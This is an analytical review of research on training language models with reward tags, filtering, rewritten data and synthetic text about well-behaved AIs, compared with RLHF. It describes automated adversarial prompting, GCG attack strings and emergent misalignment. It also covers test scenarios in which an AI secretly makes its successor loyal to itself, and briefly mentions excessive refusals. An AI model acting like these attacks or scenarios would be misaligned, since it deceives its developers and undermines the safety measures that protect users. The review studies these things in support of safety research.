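In their post on the 2023 experiments, Korbak and colleagues call conditioning "highly related to quantilization" and expect it to be less prone to reward hacking, because the model gains nothing by exceeding the threshold. Their toxicity tag covered about 5 per cent of sentences, so conditioning on it could make a sentence that the classifier misjudged at most 20 times as common, averaged over contexts. A harm with a base probability of one in a million would therefore rise to at most one in 50,000, but one with a base probability of one in twenty could become a certainty. MIRI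 likewise notes that quantilization depends strongly on the choice of base distribution, and for a tagged model that distribution is mostly web text.

### A tag for every sentence

The average of 20 hides a good deal of variation. When each sentence has its own tag, the limit for the next sentence depends on h, the text so far:

p(sentence | good, h) ≤ p(sentence | h) / p(good | h)

In the middle of an online quarrel, perhaps one sentence in 1,000 is clean enough for a GOOD tag, so conditioning on GOOD can make a sentence at most 1,000 times as likely there. If half of those GOOD sentences are politely worded threats that the classifier missed, a model prompted with GOOD will threaten someone half the time, even though such threats were only one in 2,000 of the sentences that followed similar quarrels in the corpus.

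The factors also multiply across sentences. If the tag covers 5 per cent of the alternatives for each of ten sentences, a passage can become up to 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, times as probable as before. The true figure is smaller because GOOD sentences tend to follow GOOD sentences. If half the sentences after a GOOD sentence are also GOOD, the figure is 20 · 2⁹, or about 10,000, which is still too large to guarantee much.

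In the 2023 study, only the opening sentence of generated prose had a GOOD tag, which largely avoids this compounding, perhaps by accident. Tags missing in training were missing at random, so a perfect predictor would treat missing tags as uninformative, and the single factor of 20 would apply to the whole passage. In generated code, every line had its own GOOD tag, so the factors compound. If four lines in five are clean in each context, the factor can reach about 70,000 over fifty lines.

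The same difficulty arises whenever a quantilizer acts repeatedly. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and a commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* warns that correlated episodes, such as successive days of stock trading, can multiply the harm. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions by assuming that costs are independent.

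Sentence tags also don't account for how a sentence affects what follows. Suppose two opening sentences are equally common and equally clean, but one leads to a clean second sentence 90 per cent of the time and the other only 10 per cent. Sentence tagging leaves the two openings equally probable, whereas conditioning on the whole passage being clean would make the first nine times as probable as the second. RLHF with a suitable score for the whole reply would do the same.

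### Lucky outcomes

So far the tag has depended only on the text. Trouble begins when it records what happened afterwards. Suppose a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and loses 10 otherwise, while a safe act always pays 5. The gamble is worth −8 on average. A developer collects records in which people chose each act half the time, labels each record with its payoff, and prompts the trained model with a payoff of at least 8. Only gambles ever paid that much, so the model always gambles:

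p(gamble | payoff ≥ 8) = 0.5 · 0.1 / 0.05 = 1

More data won't help, because this correctly describes what people did when they won 10, even though it is the wrong thing to do. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrated the failure with a decision transformer, a sequence model that takes a desired reward as input. In the paper's game, one act always gave a reward of 1, but the transformer averaged −0.02 because it kept gambling.

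A more modest target sometimes solves the problem. In the example, asking for exactly 5 selects the safe act. But in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) construct a case in which no target works. One act wins 90 per cent of the time and makes up 10 per cent of the data, while the other wins 10 per cent of the time and makes up the remaining 90 per cent. Wins from each act therefore make up 9 per cent of the records, so a model that conditions on winning picks each act half the time. It wins half its games, whereas always picking the first act would win 90 per cent of them.

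The equivalence with RLHF also breaks down here. Write a for the act. Reinforcement learning can change only the probability of the act and not the luck that follows, so its optimum depends on the average payoff, while the noisy tag averages after the exponential:

RLHF: π\*(a) ∝ p(a) · exp(β · E[R | a])

Noisy tag: p(a | good) ∝ p(a) · E[exp(βR) | a]

With β = 1 and equal base probabilities, the RLHF policy gambles about twice in a million tries, while the policy conditioned on the noisy tag gambles 94 per cent of the time. This is because exponentiating the reward makes a single win of 10 outweigh all the other outcomes. The proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* treats the probability of a whole trajectory as adjustable, but an agent can't adjust the part that depends on chance.

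For a toxicity tag there is no such part. The classifier scores the words, the model writes the words, and writing the same sentence again gets the same score. Brandfonbrener and colleagues make this precise by bounding how far the average result can fall short of the target:

shortfall ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

Here ε is the chance that the environment departs from its predictable course at any step, α is the share of the data that reached the target, and H is the number of steps. When a model writes text by itself and the tag depends only on that text, ε is zero. A perfectly trained model then gets exactly the score it was prompted with, if some of the data had that score.

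Tags based on consequences, by contrast, can depend on things the model doesn't control. If a developer tagged investment newsletters by whether their tips made money, the ones tagged GOOD would include many reckless bets that happened to pay off. A conversation tagged by whether the customer left satisfied includes the customer's words, which the model doesn't write. Paster and colleagues address this problem by grouping records that differ only in luck and labeling them all with the group's average. Every gamble in the example would then be labeled −8, and a model asked for 5 would choose the safe act. This method scored the full 1.0 in their gambling game, and it raised the result from 0.80 to 0.99 on a version of Connect Four where the opponent played partly at random.

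### What the equivalence leaves out

The equivalence concerns the distributions that perfect training would reach, but real training ends early and uses limited data. In a sample of 50 texts, continuation D has a 60 per cent chance of not appearing, and a tagged model trained without it has to estimate its probability from similar texts. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also show that their bound on the damage from a given prediction error grows in proportion to 1/α. A rarer tag therefore requires a more accurate predictor, so a strict threshold increases the amount of data needed as well as reducing safety.

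Noise in the tag might matter too. Jourdan and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities*, study estimating simple distributions, such as a bell curve with an unknown centre, from n samples labelled good or bad. The error shrinks like 1/√n when the labels are noisy and can shrink like 1/n when they are exact, but the faster rate requires an estimator that rules out every candidate distribution contradicted by a label. Ordinary next-token training doesn't do this, so the result gives little reason to expect exact tags to speed up language model training.

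In RLHF, developers seldom train to the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a certain distance from p. For the same drift, the penalty yields a higher score from the reward model but no more true reward. One reader of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* noted that developers can drop the penalty if they tune the usual update rule, proximal policy optimization, to take small steps. The resulting model is somewhere between p and a higher-reward distribution, and the formula for π\* doesn't determine where.

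The two methods also tend to make different errors when the network cannot represent its target exactly, because training on tagged text minimizes KL(target ‖ model) and RLHF minimizes KL(model ‖ target). Suppose the target is the hard-tag distribution, with C at 0.90 and D at 0.10. A model that always writes C has an infinite KL(target ‖ model), because it gives D zero probability, but its KL(model ‖ target) is only 0.11. A model that writes A a tenth of the time and otherwise follows the target has a KL(target ‖ model) of 0.11 but an infinite KL(model ‖ target), because the target gives A zero probability. When the fit is imperfect, training on tagged text should therefore tend to let some bad text through, while RLHF should tend to lose some of the variety in good text.

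In practice, the p in the two formulas also differs, because RLHF usually starts after supervised finetuning. The equivalence ignores the difference between a fixed corpus and a model's own samples as well. According to the forum version of the 2022 paper, a model rewarded for inoffensive text can quickly learn to avoid curse words, so its samples soon contain few of them and training shifts to subtler insults. The share of curse words in a fixed corpus stays the same throughout training. To go beyond a single round of conditioning, a developer has to tag the model's own output and train again, or amplify the tag's effect during generation.

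## The 2023 experiments on toxicity, private data and code style

The formulas describe networks that have learned their training distribution perfectly, but Korbak and colleagues tested tags on small networks trained with limited compute. All their models used the architecture of GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-3, their standard for general ability, has about 1,400 times as many parameters. The training set had 3.32 billion tokens, the compute-optimal amount for a network of this size according to a published scaling law.

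### Three tasks and their scorers

The toxicity and private data experiments used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection. The code style experiment used 1.5 million Python files from GitHub. Each task had its own scorer. The misalignment score is the negative of the reward, so lower is better.

The toxicity scorer was Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments. It counts a comment as toxic if the comment is rude or unreasonable enough that a reader might well leave the discussion. The misalignment score is the probability Detoxify assigns to a text being toxic.

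The private-data scorer, Scrubadub, uses a program that recognizes names and fixed patterns that detect items such as email addresses, phone numbers, credit card numbers and login details. The score is the number of detected items per character. The code scorer, pycodestyle, counts violations of PEP 8, the Python style guide, also per character. It checks only style, so code with no violations can still give wrong answers.

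The group graded each model by generating 4,096 texts of 10 to 128 tokens without a prompt and averaging their scores. They used sampling settings that favour likely tokens and exclude the least likely ones. The scores therefore reflect how the models behave as people usually run them, and are less informative about the rarest texts they could write.

### How far the scores fell

Mean toxicity was 0.0141 for the model with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 for the model with conditional training, about a thirteenth as much. If every text were either plainly toxic or plainly harmless, that would mean 58 toxic texts out of 4,096 with ordinary pretraining and four or five with conditional training. Korbak and colleagues also measured the worst outputs by estimating the highest score to expect among 25 samples, and found drops of similar size.

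The tagged model's average score of 0.0011 was still about twice the 0.00056 cutoff for a GOOD tag, which a perfect predictor's opening sentence would never exceed. Part of the gap comes from the grading, because the group scored training text sentence by sentence but scored each sample as a whole, and only the sample's first sentence had a tag. Another part probably arises because the network fits its training distribution imperfectly, so it sometimes produces text above the cutoff even after a GOOD tag.

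All five methods that used the scores reduced unwanted text. For tagging and filtering, the misalignment scores fell throughout training without a clear plateau, which suggests that more data would have lowered them further. When a reader of the group's post asked whether the results would hold for models with billions of parameters, Korbak and colleagues replied that they weren't sure, but that the trend with more data was weak evidence for a similar trend with larger models.

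The same programs tagged the training text and graded the output. If Detoxify misses politely worded threats, a model can learn them from text tagged GOOD, and the evaluation then counts them as clean. On private data, a model can lower its score just by writing less about people and places. The experiments therefore show that tagging lowers the scores these programs assign. Human readers, or at least a different classifier, would have to establish how much of the drop is a real improvement.

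This problem affects comparisons between the five methods less, because they all used the same scorers. But the group chose thresholds and similar settings partly by the misalignment scores of samples. That probably makes the published scores slightly optimistic for every method that has such settings, which ordinary pretraining does not.

The preferences were also simple. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the study's contexts as limited and recommends replacing programmatic rewards with estimates of human preferences. The criticism fits the code checker best, since Detoxify is already a classifier of human preferences. The review also found little research on how the approach scales with model size or with more complex preferences. Scoring each sentence for accuracy and usefulness is much harder than scoring it for insults.

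### Attacks with adversarial prompts

Korbak and colleagues used InstructGPT to automate attacks on the models, because unprompted samples don't show how a model behaves when someone is trying to provoke it. For toxicity, they started from a pool of prompts already known to provoke language models. For the other two tasks, they wrote the first prompts by hand.

In each round, the target model first wrote 512 responses to every new prompt, and the prompt's strength u was their average misalignment score. On the code task, the group scored the prompt and the response together. Next, they drew four prompts from the pool with probabilities proportional to exp(u/β). With β = 0.1, the value for toxicity, a prompt that scored 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be drawn as one that scored 0.1. Finally, they asked InstructGPT for five incomplete sentences that a model would probably complete offensively,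 filled in the first four with the chosen prompts, and had it write the fifth. They sampled 20 completions this way and added them to the pool.

The group ran ten rounds and repeated the whole procedure ten times for each model and task. On toxicity and private data, the tagged model's average score after ten rounds was as low as a tenth of the score of the model with ordinary pretraining, and well below that model's score after a single round. But scores for every method were still rising at the end, so the experiment measures how quickly an attacker makes progress, not how high a more patient attacker could push the scores.

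The averages also cover the whole pool of prompts, including weak ones, and the results for the strongest prompts are more mixed. On toxicity, the best attack on the ordinary model scored 0.96 and the best on the tagged model scored 0.16. On private data, the best attack on the tagged model produced 0.058 items per character, compared with 0.036 for the best attack on the ordinary model. The attack on the tagged model was a list of five made-up email addresses, and a model that continues the list will write more addresses.

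Because GOOD came before the prompt, this attack gave the model a GOOD tag followed by an email address, a combination it should almost never have seen in training. The tag and the text conflicted, and the model seems to have followed the text. The harm may be small here, because the detector counts invented addresses as well as real ones.

Unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of every token in a badly scored sentence, was by far the most robust method on toxicity. The strongest prompt against it scored only 0.008. This result was surprising, but it held when the group checked it on a fixed set of provocative prompts. On private data, though, unlikelihood training was the least robust method. Its toxicity model was also poor at ordinary language tasks. Its cutoff of 0.00078 was so strict that the travel note's harmless advice about the coat, at 0.0009, would count as text to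 suppress. The model may be hard to provoke partly because it learned to avoid much normal English as well as toxic text.

### General ability

Korbak and colleagues first measured ability by the distance from GPT-3. They drew 4,096 texts from GPT-3 and computed

KL(GPT-3 ‖ π) ≈ (1/4096) Σ log(p_GPT-3(x) / π(x))

where π is the small model. The result is large if π gives low probability to texts that GPT-3 writes often. For code they used Codex, a related model for programming, in GPT-3's place.

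This measure favours ordinary pretraining, as the paper acknowledges, because GPT-3 was trained that way, with nothing to discourage offensive text. Suppose one GPT-3 text in a hundred is an insult, and a tagged model is a thousand times less likely than GPT-3 to produce them. Those texts alone add 0.01 · log 1000 = 0.07 to the tagged model's divergence, even though its developers wanted this change. GPT-3's text also lacks tags, which raises the divergence further. The measure is better at detecting serious damage, and the group found it sensitive to repetitive or broken output.

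They then compared methods on both measures at once. A method is on the Pareto frontier if no other method does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. Of the methods that used the scores, only tagging was on the frontier for all three tasks. On toxicity, it beat the other four on both measures. A caption in the paper makes the same claim for code style, but the main text reports a lower misalignment score for filtering on that task, so the claim can't be right.

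Direct tests of ability avoid the bias towards GPT-3. In LAMBADA, a model has to predict the last word of a passage, which requires understanding the whole passage. The tagged models were slightly more accurate at this than the ordinary ones. GLUE is a set of tasks such as judging sentiment or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The group finetuned each model separately on eight of these tasks, three times per task. The models generate no text in this test, so the results depend on how useful their internal representations are.

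| Training method | GLUE average, toxicity models | GLUE average, private-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A network with random starting weights scored 53.4 after the same finetuning, and OpenAI's GPT-2 small scored 76.0. The differences between tagging and ordinary pretraining are negligible compared with that gap, and about the size of the variation between repeated runs. Some other ways of using the reward scores do harm performance. For example, reward-weighted regression lost most of the benefit of pretraining on the toxicity task.

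Tagging did worse on HumanEval, a test in which models write short programs and automatic checks determine whether they work. All the methods that used style scores fell behind ordinary pretraining. Only filtering closed the gap, and only when each model had 100 attempts at a problem. Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression also matched or beat tagging.

The way the group ran HumanEval may explain some of this. They put GOOD in front of the problem and then blocked both tags, so the model had to write whole functions without the tag it had seen before nearly every line in training. Attention to style may also have used some of a very small network's capacity. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the prose tasks support the claim that tagging doesn't reduce ability.

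Tagging and, to a lesser degree, filtering also made the output less varied. The group measured variety by the entropy of the words across 2,048 samples, which is high when a model uses many words about equally often. Some loss is unavoidable, since a model that imitates the cleanest 5 per cent of sentences has fewer kinds of sentence to imitate. The tagged models didn't repeat themselves more within a text, and no method came close to the collapse onto a few outputs that pure reward maximization can cause.

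### Tags throughout training or only at the end

The study's best-known claim is that training on human preferences works better from the start of pretraining than as a later correction. To test this, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models that had completed 50 or 90 per cent of their training and used each of the five methods to train them on the remaining tokens. They chose a new learning rate and batch size for each method. The late runs used the same documents in the same order, so all the models saw the same amount of text.

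On private data, the results were as follows. The last column converts each score into the average distance between detected items.

| When the feedback was used | Tokens with feedback | Misalignment score | Characters per detected item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 | 770 |
| Last 50 per cent | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 | 560 |
| Last 10 per cent | about 330 million | 0.0023 | 430 |

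The paper's text says the last run was finetuned on "3.3B tokens". That must be a mistake, because 3.3 billion is the whole training set and the setup leaves roughly 330 million for this run. Korbak repeats the figure in his thesis. The paper also describes feedback throughout pretraining as two to three times more effective than the short finetuning run, but 0.0023 is only 1.8 times 0.0013.

The gap was also significant on toxicity, but the group makes no such claim for code style. Early tags also helped against attacks. On private data, the fully tagged model took ten rounds of adversarial prompting to reach the score that a late-tagged model had after one.

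The comparison favoured finetuning in giving it 10 or 50 per cent of the training budget, when developers often devote well under 2 per cent to it. But late tagging was at a disadvantage because the ordinary models had never seen the two tags. The group had to add them to the vocabulary, starting each from the average of the existing tokens plus a little noise. Both alignment and ability dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens afterwards. That is almost a third of the shorter run, so some of that run's deficit may come from having to learn two new symbols.

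"Finetuning" also has an unusual meaning here. The late runs continued training on the same web text, with scores attached, whereas the supervised stage of OpenAI's InstructGPT used example answers written by people. A few thousand carefully written examples might have worked better or worse than 330 million tokens of scored web pages.

### The missing comparison with RLHF

None of these published runs used RLHF. Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression come from reinforcement learning, but both only reweight a fixed text, so neither is an RL baseline.

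In a footnote to the paper, Korbak and colleagues reported that they tried RL with a KL penalty but "decided to exclude" these runs because the results weren't competitive with supervised finetuning. In the post, they gave a different reason, that supervised finetuning allowed a more "apples-to-apples" comparison. Both reasons can be true. Supervised finetuning lets researchers use the same data, budget and objective early and late in training, which RL does not.

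So one research group, with one setup and a 124-million-parameter model, could not get RL to work as well as supervised finetuning on these tasks. The excluded runs were not a win for RLHF, but the paper doesn't report their scores or how much effort went into tuning them, so readers can't tell whether the method or the setup caused the weaker results.

The setup may plausibly be at fault, because RL can only learn from differences in reward between the model's own samples. The ordinary model's unprompted texts had a mean toxicity of 0.0141, so a batch of 64 would contain the equivalent of about one toxic text, and the other 63 would contribute almost nothing to the update. Provocative prompts would produce more toxic text to learn from. We can only guess whether this happened in the unpublished runs.

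The experiments support the claim in the abstract of Korbak's thesis that early feedback tends to be more effective than feedback used "only during supervised finetuning". They don't show that tagging beats RLHF. The paper's own abstract is easy to misread on this point because it claims much better results than "standard LM pretraining followed by finetuning with feedback", and by 2023 many readers would have taken that phrase to mean RLHF.

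Korbak and colleagues expected tagging to need more data than RLHF to produce an assistant like ChatGPT. Rather than presenting it as a replacement, they suggested that it could reduce the amount of RLHF needed afterwards. They considered this worthwhile partly because they expected a tagged model to be safer in other respects. The study didn't test tagging followed by RLHF.

### The fresh start hypothesis

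To explain why early feedback did better, Korbak and colleagues proposed the fresh start hypothesis, that "it is easier to learn desirable behavior than to forget undesirable behavior." They admitted they had no strong evidence for it.

Their main evidence was that language models resist forgetting their training data, and earlier work had found that larger models resist more. If bad behaviour persists in the same way, it would be harder to remove from larger models. But finetuning against toxicity pushes models to forget, which the new training in that earlier work did not do, and the group noted that nobody knew whether large models would still resist. They still called the circumstantial evidence a "powerful argument" for using preferences from the start of training.

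The paper's own runs fit a simpler explanation equally well. The models that started training on feedback late also saw fewer scored tokens, so the better results of the models that started earlier could come from the amount of feedback instead of its timing. The paper ties alignment closely to the amount of feedback a model receives, and the scores were still falling at the end of training, as one would expect if quantity mattered. The fresh start hypothesis makes the stronger prediction that the same amount of tagged text would do more good early in training than late.

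An appendix plots one comparison of this kind for toxicity, with tags on either the first or the second half of the training text, but the paper's discussion of finetuning draws no conclusion from it. The comparison would also be hard to interpret, because the model with early tags finishes training on untagged web text that includes insults, and may pick up the toxic language it had learned to avoid.

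PaLM 2 got good results with tags on only part of its training text, which suggests that the amount of tagged text isn't all that matters. However, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* points out that Google also trained on far more text.

Later work on timing has complicated the hypothesis further. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters and started safety measures at different points. Under ordinary sampling, the safest models were often those whose safety measures began after 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining. Starting immediately was best when generation used a harmfulness tag. However, the models with later starts had trained only on text rated safe until then, so they had little bad behaviour to unlearn.

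## Safety results for tagged and curated pretraining in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 experiments tested what small models write unprompted or in response to adversarial prompts. Chatbots also receive direct requests for harmful help, so later studies measure the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with.

Researchers can measure this rate on the base model, after safety tuning (supervised finetuning that includes example refusals), and again after benign finetuning (later training on harmless material such as school mathematics). Companies routinely use benign finetuning to improve a skill, but it can unintentionally make a model refuse less often.

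Four studies from 2025 and 2026 compared models pretrained on modified text with models pretrained on ordinary text, after giving both the same further training. Three used only supervised finetuning for this step, and the fourth added DPO. None used RLHF, so like the 2023 paper, they don't show how changing the pretraining text compares with RLHF.

### Rewritten text, refusals and tags

Maini and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web text that they had scored for safety from 0 (harmless) to 5. A language model rewrote passages with scores of 1 to 3 to explain the danger or the history behind them. In one example, the caption of an old postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent tells a child what happened and why it was wrong. Passages with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone declines a harmful request, and the group turned those dialogues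 into moral education articles. The group also inserted a harmfulness tag into unsafe passages.

Base models don't reliably answer requests, so the group had them complete half-finished harmful texts instead. The standard model completed 44 per cent of the texts harmfully, and the safety-pretrained model 11 per cent. After safety tuning, both models had harmful response rates near zero on four standard sets of harmful requests, so testing only at this stage would not have shown any benefit from the new pretraining.

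The difference reappeared after finetuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Maini and colleagues say that the standard model's rate nearly quadrupled. If it rose to the 38.8 per cent they report elsewhere, it started at about 10 per cent, which is not very near zero. They then added their measures one at a time and repeated the test.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after benign finetuning |
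|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 text plus rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |
| All of these plus harmfulness tags | about 8% |
| Ordinary web text, with tags only in finetuning | about 30% |

Removing unsafe text made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the model not learning how to respond to harmful material it has never seen. Filtering did reduce toxicity in the 2023 study, but that study mostly measured whether a model produced insults unprompted. Refusing to help with fraud is a different task because the model has to recognize fraud first.

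Safer models sometimes refuse harmless requests, such as a question about killing a computer process. The group checked for this with 300 harmless requests on touchy subjects and found no loss of helpfulness, although they mention "modest impacts" from excessive refusal in their paper's introduction.

### How much the tags added

The rewritten text, refusals and moral education account for most of the improvement. Together they lowered the rate from 38.8 to 20.0 per cent, and the tagged model's rate was about 12 points lower still, at 8 per cent.

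The tag may not account for the whole 12-point drop. The tagged models were also trained on tagged examples during instruction tuning. They were probably trained on raw harmful passages too, while the untagged models were given only rewritten versions. Some of the drop may also come from Safe Beam Search, the decoding method that discards continuations likely to be followed by the tag. Maini and colleagues tested their model with and without this search, but they don't specify which version gave the 8 per cent.

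Safety pretraining lowered the attack success rate on the base model even without the search. Neither the prompt nor the decoding used the tag in that setting, so the tag could have helped only by changing what the model learned about harmful text. The rewritten data alone could also explain the result.

Maini and colleagues compare the 30 per cent in the table's last row with the 8 per cent above it, and conclude that tags have to be there from pretraining because later training doesn't remove what a model has already learned. But the 30 per cent model learned from ordinary web text, while the 8 per cent model apparently had the rewritten data as well. It is fairer to compare each with a model that had the same pretraining text and no tags. On that comparison, tags in finetuning cut the rate by about a quarter (from 38.8 to 30 per cent), and tags in pretraining cut it by about 60 per cent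 (from 20 to 8 per cent). Tags in pretraining still work better, but their advantage is much smaller than the nearly fourfold difference between 30 and 8 per cent.

The group tried tags at 3, 5 and 10 per cent of positions in unsafe text, and 5 per cent gave the lowest attack success rate.

### When to begin

Sam and colleagues used the same data and model size to study when to introduce safety measures. They trained four models on 600 billion tokens each. For three of them, they introduced the measures after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of the tokens and used only text rated safe before that point. They trained the fourth entirely on text rated safe, which amounts to filtering.

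They generated text in two ways. Ordinary sampling drew each token from the model's ten most likely choices, and Safe Beam Search used the tag. The best starting point depended on the way of generating text, but it also depended on the attack:

| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After safety tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
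| After benign finetuning | about 20% | 0% |
| Optimized attack strings | little difference | 20% or 60% |

The attack strings in the last row come from GCG, an algorithm that searches for characters to add to a harmful request so that the model is likely to begin its reply with "Sure". Safe Beam Search got its best results on plain requests with an immediate start, but a delayed start gave it better protection against these strings. The better choice may therefore depend on whether a developer worries more about determined attackers or ordinary misuse.

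Sam and colleagues offer a hypothesis for each column. For Safe Beam Search, a model that sees the tag from the start can refine its estimate of the tag's probability over all 600 billion tokens, while one that starts after 60 per cent has only the last 240 billion. For ordinary sampling, they suggest that safety training may have a deeper effect once the model has a good grasp of language and facts, and that if it comes too early, the model may learn shallow rules instead.

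Models that started earlier also saw more safety text. The amount alone can't explain the results for ordinary sampling, since the model with the most safety text was often not the safest. The reported spread in those results comes from repeated sampling, and each starting point seems to have had only one pretraining run, so the difference between starting at 20 and at 60 per cent could easily be chance. The safe-only model was the least safe base model under ordinary sampling, which agrees with the earlier study's result for filtering.

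They also trained versions with rewritten text and refusals but no tags, which partly isolates the tag's effect. For each model, they fitted a linear classifier to the last-layer activations and measured how well it distinguished safe web text from harmful text. The classifier did best on models trained with tags from the start. Without tags, starting early improved the separation only a little. This supports the 2023 idea that a model learns what bad text is like by learning to predict its label. It is weaker evidence about behavior, since a model can recognize a harmful request and still comply with it.

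### Text about well-behaved AI systems

A developer can also shape a model's behaviour by choosing its training text, without scoring or tagging anything. The web contains many stories and essays about machines that deceive their makers. A model trained on this text and prompted with "You are an AI assistant" may predict that the assistant will do the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by varying the text about AI in the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models.

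They wrote 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the new system either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The group then used language models to write millions of articles, stories and lecture transcripts in which an AI faces a similar choice and acts well. These made up about 1 per cent of the training text for one model. Another model had the same amount of text about AIs that act badly, and a third had almost no text about AI.

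The table shows the share of questions on which each model chose the bad action. The last two columns are for models after supervised finetuning and DPO, the first with no special instruction and the second with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Base model | After SFT and DPO | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Without text about AI | 31% | 31% | 28% |
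| Plus text about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Plus text about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 13% | 9% |

The text about good behaviour had by far the largest effect. Later training narrowed the gap between this model and the ordinary one from 36 points to 22, or to 25 with the instruction. (The group's early figures for base models were 41 and 4 per cent. In those runs, the text about well-behaved AIs went into a corpus from which they had removed other text about AI.)

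The group wrote the synthetic text around the test scenarios. To check whether the models had simply learned the answers, it held back 1,503 questions from a textbook and produced no documents for them. On these, the base model's rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent, so the effect extended beyond the scenarios in the training text. The short questions only measure which of two labelled actions a model selects. A model of this size isn't capable enough for a realistic test of what it would do over a long task.

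The baseline after finetuning was also rather weak. The safety examples in the supervised and DPO stages were mostly about misuse and toxic language, not about AIs that deceive or seek power, and they had no effect on the model trained without text about AI. OLMo 3 7B, an openly documented model from another group, was trained without any of this special text and chose the bad action on only 15 per cent of the questions. Its training also includes reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, which isn't RLHF. The two models differ in many other ways, but this result suggests that better post-training could close much of the gap.

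After finetuning, the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs throughout pretraining behaved better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make it easier for later training to target such behaviour. But when they added the same kind of text only near the end of pretraining, the finetuned models chose the bad action about 45 per cent of the time.

Good examples worked when added late in pretraining as well as early. A model that read 500 million tokens of them in the last 1 per cent of its training chose the bad action on 0.9 per cent of the questions before finetuning and 15 per cent after. The model that read ten times as much of this text, spread over the whole of pretraining, chose it on 9 per cent before finetuning and 13 per cent after. These results are some evidence against the view that preferences must be learned first, although a model that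 read the text in the last 9 per cent of training chose the bad action more often after finetuning, on 24 per cent of the questions.

### A special token for a good character

Tice and colleagues also tried a method that looks more like tagging. They added a special token to the vocabulary and used it only as the name of a character in 28,872 stories. The character behaved admirably, following a list of principles. They then told the model that it was this character and asked it the same questions.

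Unlike the reward tag GOOD, which marks a sentence as good regardless of who wrote it, this token refers to a character in the story. Both give the developer a symbol that had not been used on the web, and so had no association with villainous robots.

The model trained on stories containing the token chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model, but more often than the model trained on articles about well-behaved AIs. Some or all of the improvement over the ordinary model may have come from removing text about AI from the corpus, which alone lowered the rate from 45 to 31 per cent in the main experiment. The articles had an advantage over the stories because they described the same kinds of high-stakes choice as the test, while much of the stories' text was plot and scenery. A fair test of the token would put it into the articles in place of the word "AI", and Tice and colleagues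 propose a comparison of this kind.

### What later finetuning undoes

The GSM8K results suggest that safe behaviour learned in pretraining lasts better than safe behaviour learned in safety tuning. Tice and colleagues looked for the same pattern by finetuning their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, but didn't find it. Every model, including the ordinary one, kept roughly the same rate as before. In a preliminary test with less data, some models had seemed to drift back to their behaviour before safety training, but the group dropped that claim when the larger test didn't show the drift.

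The two studies don't necessarily conflict. In the work by Maini and colleagues, safety tuning had greatly lowered the standard model's compliance with harmful requests, so further training could undo a lot. In the later study, finetuning had moved the ordinary model only from 45 to 35 per cent, which left little to undo. The tests also differ. Finetuning on mathematics teaches a model to answer whatever it is asked, which directly undermines refusals but has no obvious bearing on a choice between two actions in a story. The evidence for lasting protection is therefore limited to refusing harmful requests and to models of one size.

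In a harder test, Tice and colleagues finetuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. All four models showed this effect, and none of the four kinds of pretraining text consistently reduced it. After finetuning on risky financial advice, the model pretrained on many texts about well-behaved AIs recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

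### Comments inside the training text

Scoring each passage separately can miss dangers that arise when harmless passages are combined. Suppose one document explains what a drug does and another explains how the body absorbs it. Both would pass a safety classifier, but a model that has learned from both could work out how to poison someone. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, address this by inserting short comments on safety between sentences of the training text at regular intervals. The model learns to predict these comments, and so learns to assess what it has just read or written. The comments serve the same purpose as labels placed after passages, but are written in ordinary language.

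In models of 1.7 billion parameters, the comments improved the models' ability to tell safe text from unsafe and substantially reduced the success of attacks by prompting and finetuning. Li and colleagues also built MedSafetyWorld, an artificial setting in which models easily combine safe facts into unsafe actions. There the comments prevented such actions better than filtering or rewriting did, as one would expect, since there is nothing to remove or rewrite when every sentence is safe. The setting was designed to be this way, and it doesn't show how often real models combine safe facts into unsafe actions.

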